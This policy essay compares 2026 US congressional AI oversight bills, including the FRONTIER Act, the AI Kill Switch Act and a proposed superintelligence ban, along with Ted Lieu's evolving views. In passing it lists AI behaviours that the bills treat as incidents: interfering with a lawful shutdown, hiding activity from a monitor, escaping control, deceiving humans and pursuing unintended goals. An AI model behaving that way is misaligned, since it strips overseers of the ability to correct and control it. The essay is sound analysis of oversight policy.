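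| Strongest power | Suspend a model's development, release or internal use before any harm | Order a shutdown after an incident | Refuse approval for release |
| Highest civil fine | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million per day | None in Roll Call's account |
| Last known step | Referral to two committees, 23 July 2026 | In committee, late August 2026 | Announcement, 23 September 2026 |

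### The June draft

On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, who had chaired the House task force, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). They wanted comments before introducing a bill, as Obernolte's office explained in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft ran to 269 pages, according to ArcaMax, and most of them dealt with subjects other than oversight, such as job training, fraud and research.

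The draft would have given a legal basis to an existing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department. Some websites incorrectly reported that the draft would create a new agency. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had created the center, so a later secretary could presumably close it.

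The draft would still have changed CAISI a great deal. CAISI's director could have written binding rules for auditors and granted and revoked their licenses, while the commerce secretary wrote the rules for developers. Together they would have had much of the power that Lieu wanted for an agency in 2023, without the creation of a new organization.

The main duties would have fallen on companies that had trained a frontier model and earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Each would have had to publish a framework explaining how it measures and reduces catastrophic risk, then hire a licensed auditor to check whether it followed the framework and whether the framework was good enough. The auditor would have had access to the company's staff, systems and unedited records, and would have reported to CAISI, which could have referred problems to the attorney general. A court could have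 fined the company up to $1 million per violation per day. CAISI could not have ordered anyone to withhold or withdraw a model.

The draft addressed the dangers that H.R. 4223 had left out. It defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to come from the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

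The draft set a less demanding standard for safety. A company's precautions would be acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Applying that standard means judging how much danger the public should accept in return for better technology, and the draft left much of that judgment to a private auditor the company had chosen.

### The dispute over state laws

The draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still have regulated what happens from a model's release onward. The draft's findings justified this by describing model development as a matter of national economic importance that needs uniform federal oversight.

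The co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission, including Lieu, rejected the draft on the day it came out. In the *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026), they wrote that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and could not serve as a basis for productive discussion. They did not name the provisions they objected to, so the statement alone does not show how much their objections concerned state laws.

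Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", the Washington Examiner reported. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but "net-negative as written" because it would displace so many state laws. He wanted Congress to fix the draft and pass it.

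Whether he was right depends on what the states would otherwise have done and how well the federal rules worked. The timing supports his concern. The ban on state laws had no delayed start, but developers had a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors, so a state could have gone up to a year without its own safety rules before the main federal duties replaced them.

### What changed in the FRONTIER Act

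Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version of the draft's oversight provisions, with two more sponsors from each party. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the Speaker referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee.

The FRONTIER Act never mentions CAISI. It would give the rulemaking and licensing powers to an under secretary of commerce for AI security, "a new officer" according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office (2026). A separate House Science Committee text dated 22 June (2026) would establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" inside NIST. This looks like CAISI under a slightly different name, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors may have expected another bill to deal with CAISI.

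The bill also sorts developers by size, and each group must meet the requirements for the groups below it:

- Every developer of a frontier model must publish a report on each new model, including the results of its risk assessments, and tell the under secretary about serious safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must publish a safety framework, pay for an outside audit each year, and register.
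- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must hire a licensed auditor to judge whether its precautions are good enough, with a report at least every six months.

The registration rule resembles Gillian Hadfield's 2023 proposal because a large developer could not legally develop or operate a frontier model without a current filing. But the filing would cover only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. The separate reports on models would be more informative, though they would not have to include the details Hadfield wanted on size and training data.

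When a licensed auditor recommends a change, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do. The auditor then has a week to give an opinion on whether that is enough, and the under secretary sees the result. The text does not directly require the developer to follow the recommendation, but the under secretary's rules could require corrective action in some circumstances.

The bill's most important addition would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or use inside the company after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only with a fresh finding. The developer can demand a hearing, where the secretary must show that the evidence supports the order, and can challenge a final order in court. Anyone who deliberately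 breaks an order could face up to ten years in prison.

This power partly addresses Carpenter and Ezell's worry that models could be stolen before release, because the secretary could act while a company was still training a model. An auditor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must also alert the secretary within 72 hours, so the government would not have to discover every danger itself.

The sponsors narrowed preemption as well. States could not impose new obligations on developers concerning transparency, outside audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk. They could still protect children, regulate how people and businesses use AI, and set rules for their own purchases. This ban is much narrower than the draft's, which would have expired after three years, but it has no end date.

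The bill forbids "new substantive obligations", but Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at frontier safety laws that California, New York and Illinois had already passed. A state could argue in court that an obligation in an existing law is not new.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, points out that the revised bill dropped the draft's whistleblower protections, which the essay describes as the draft's best-designed provision. The bill still lets any member of the public report a safety incident confidentially. An employee could use the new reporting system, but the bill would not protect them if the company found out and fired them.

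### A kill switch at Homeland Security

Lieu introduced his bill with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, days after OpenAI disclosed a cyber incident involving two of its models, according to POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The official record of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) confirms the date of introduction. PolicyRisk's bill tracker, *AI Kill Switch Act*, still listed the bill as in committee in late August.

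The bill would give powers to the secretary of homeland security, who would use them through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the department that helps protect computer networks and essential services. Companies would have to keep the ability to stop a system from running, cut off some or all of its users, or shut it down entirely. They would also have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, compared with 72 hours under the FRONTIER Act.

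An incident could be unintended behavior by an AI system that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage. It could also be behavior that hurts nobody, such as interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding what the system is doing from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Once the secretary determines, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, that an incident has occurred, he or she may order a proportionate response. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration but must obey in the meantime. It can also take the case to a federal appeals court. Violations of the rules on emergency orders carry fines of up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

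*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, says the bill authorizes the shutdown of a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower, because the secretary must first determine that an incident has happened. Some incidents involve no injury, so the government could still act before anyone was hurt. But it could not act just because a test showed that a model would help someone make a virus, a danger Lieu had stressed in 2023.

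The bill excludes anything that happens during structured testing. This is sensible, because a company that deliberately tries to make its model misbehave should not face a shutdown order for succeeding. But convincing evidence from a laboratory would therefore not be enough for an order, even if the company planned to release the model the next day.

Its definitions leave two other gaps. The bill covers a company only if it offers the system to outsiders and earns money from it, so it appears to exclude powerful models that developers keep for their own use. A kill switch also cannot shut down a model that people have downloaded and run on their own computers, so the bill does not resolve Lieu's earlier concern about such models.

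In another respect, the bill may cover too much. Its definition of a loss-of-control scenario includes any case in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, that could include a customer service program that starts offering unauthorized refunds. The bill requires a proportionate response, which should prevent a national shutdown in such a case, but companies might have to report many trivial events.

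The supporters Lieu's office named for the bill were all advocacy groups. The trade group ITI, which had endorsed his commission in 2023, was not among them. The bill would impose duties on the companies ITI represents, but one supporter, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, argued that those companies would benefit. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," he said, meaning that developers with reliable controls could sell their systems for more demanding work.

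Lieu's bill and the FRONTIER Act would also conflict if both became law. The FRONTIER Act would let federal officials, including the president, restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through an order from the commerce secretary. Another law could authorize such a restriction only by expressly referring to that rule, and Lieu's bill does not. Homeland Security could argue that it was responding to a past incident and not to an imminent risk, but an emergency would probably involve both. Congress would need to decide which department was in charge before passing both bills.

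### A new department and a ban

Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and Sanders would go much further. Their bill would ban "superintelligence", which they define as AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until Congress had set up a new department and that department had issued safety rules. After that, a company would have to submit a plan before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public.

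This is the closest any of these bills comes to Andrew Tutt's 2017 proposal for an FDA for algorithms, though oversight would start earlier in a product's life. The plan submitted before development would let officials stop a dangerous project before there was a model to steal. Approval would still face the testing problems that Carpenter and Ezell described.

Sanders based his case on the industry's own admissions, telling reporters that if its leaders acknowledge they are losing control, it would be irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. Casar said relying on companies' voluntary commitments "is not how this works in any other industry". He also said the pause would not apply to all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

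The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. The ban's reach would depend on how the law measured these abilities. A loose definition could cover a chatbot that bluffs in a card game and ban products already on sale, but a strict one might miss a system until it was dangerous.

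Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, had objected to a pause in one country without an international agreement. The bill would have the new department work with the State Department toward a worldwide ban. President Trump would be very unlikely to sign it. He had told the United Nations that week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and that whoever wins the race to superintelligence "wins".

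Even some people who share the sponsors' fears withheld full support. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, had endorsed Lieu's kill switch in July. He credited Casar and Sanders with taking superintelligence seriously but said that "a more measured approach is necessary".

### How the bills fare on Lieu's own tests

In 2023 Lieu wanted an agency because he thought it would be fast, expert and able to correct its own mistakes. None of the 2026 bills does well on all three.

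An existing department can act faster because it already has lawyers, offices and a budget. Lieu's bill gives Homeland Security 90 days to write its first rules. With the usual 30 days for public comment, that leaves 60 days to draft a rule, consider the comments and publish the result, which is very little time. The FRONTIER Act allows 180 days. Even if the under secretary licensed an auditor on the last of those days, the largest developers would have another year to hire one. The commerce secretary's emergency power would be available sooner because nothing in the bill delays it.

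A new department would take longest to start work, but under Casar and Sanders's bill, developers would have to pause until the rules were ready. The industry would therefore have a strong reason to help finish the rules, and also to press for weak ones. Under the other bills, developers carry on while officials write rules, and the public bears the risk.

The June draft did the most to secure expertise. It built on an office that already tested models. It also authorized $100 million a year for three years and let the commerce secretary pay technical staff as much as the vice president earns. The higher pay directly addressed Matthew Scherer's worry that the government cannot compete with private salaries. The FRONTIER Act contains neither the money nor the special pay, and its registration fees cover only the cost of registration. It would rely heavily on private auditors, whose number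 and quality are unknown. The bill requires an annual report to Congress on whether there are enough auditors and whether they are independent of the industry.

CISA knows a lot about attacks on computer networks, which will help with some of the incidents covered by Lieu's bill. Judging whether an AI system has hidden its intentions takes a different skill, and the bill provides no money to develop it. Casar and Sanders would give their department a board of scientific and technical advisers, but the department would have to recruit almost everyone else from the small group of people AI companies also want to hire.

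Lieu's bill makes mistakes easiest to correct. Homeland Security would have to update its definitions of covered companies and systems every year, and could broaden or narrow them. Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary could only raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, and so could narrow the law's coverage but not broaden it. This is a serious flaw because if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models could fall below the threshold, and only Congress could bring them back within the law.

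The June draft's oversight rules would have expired after three years, which would have pressed Congress to correct its own mistakes. If Congress had deadlocked, the audits would have ended along with the ban on state laws. Casar and Sanders's department could revise its safety rules but could not lift a ban that Congress had written into law.

Of these designs, the FRONTIER Act gives the government the most useful powers short of a general pause, because it covers models before release and inside the company. It would be much stronger if it added the draft's funding and whistleblower protections and allowed its thresholds to be lowered.

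### Where Lieu stands now

Lieu no longer requires federal action to wait for a commission or a new agency. He stopped insisting on a single agency during 2023, and his 2026 bill would give an existing department direct power over AI companies without a study first.

The choice to work through Homeland Security was probably partly practical. Republican leaders had made clear in 2024 that they opposed new agencies, so a bill that used an existing department was easier to offer to a Republican partner. Moran supported the bill while saying that AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should".

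House Democrats elected Lieu caucus chair on 18 November 2026. He takes up the post on 3 January, when Democrats also take control of the House, and he expects the change to bring more hearings and votes on AI. He has told the industry and the administration, "You're gonna get regulated," and on 1 December he told an audience in Washington that he would release a bill on AI safety, testing and disclosure before the end of the year (Saxena, 2026, *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch*).

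He still argues, as he did originally, that Congress should set broad standards and let agencies carry them out, because requirements written into law might need revisiting as the technology changes. A testing law could also fill the largest gap in his kill switch bill, which does nothing about a dangerous model until there has been an incident outside testing.

Lieu wants the federal standards to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he compared them to HIPAA, the 1996 health privacy law, which lets states give patients stronger protections. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding to the federal rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. Lieu and Obernolte now disagree about state laws, a question their task force left open.
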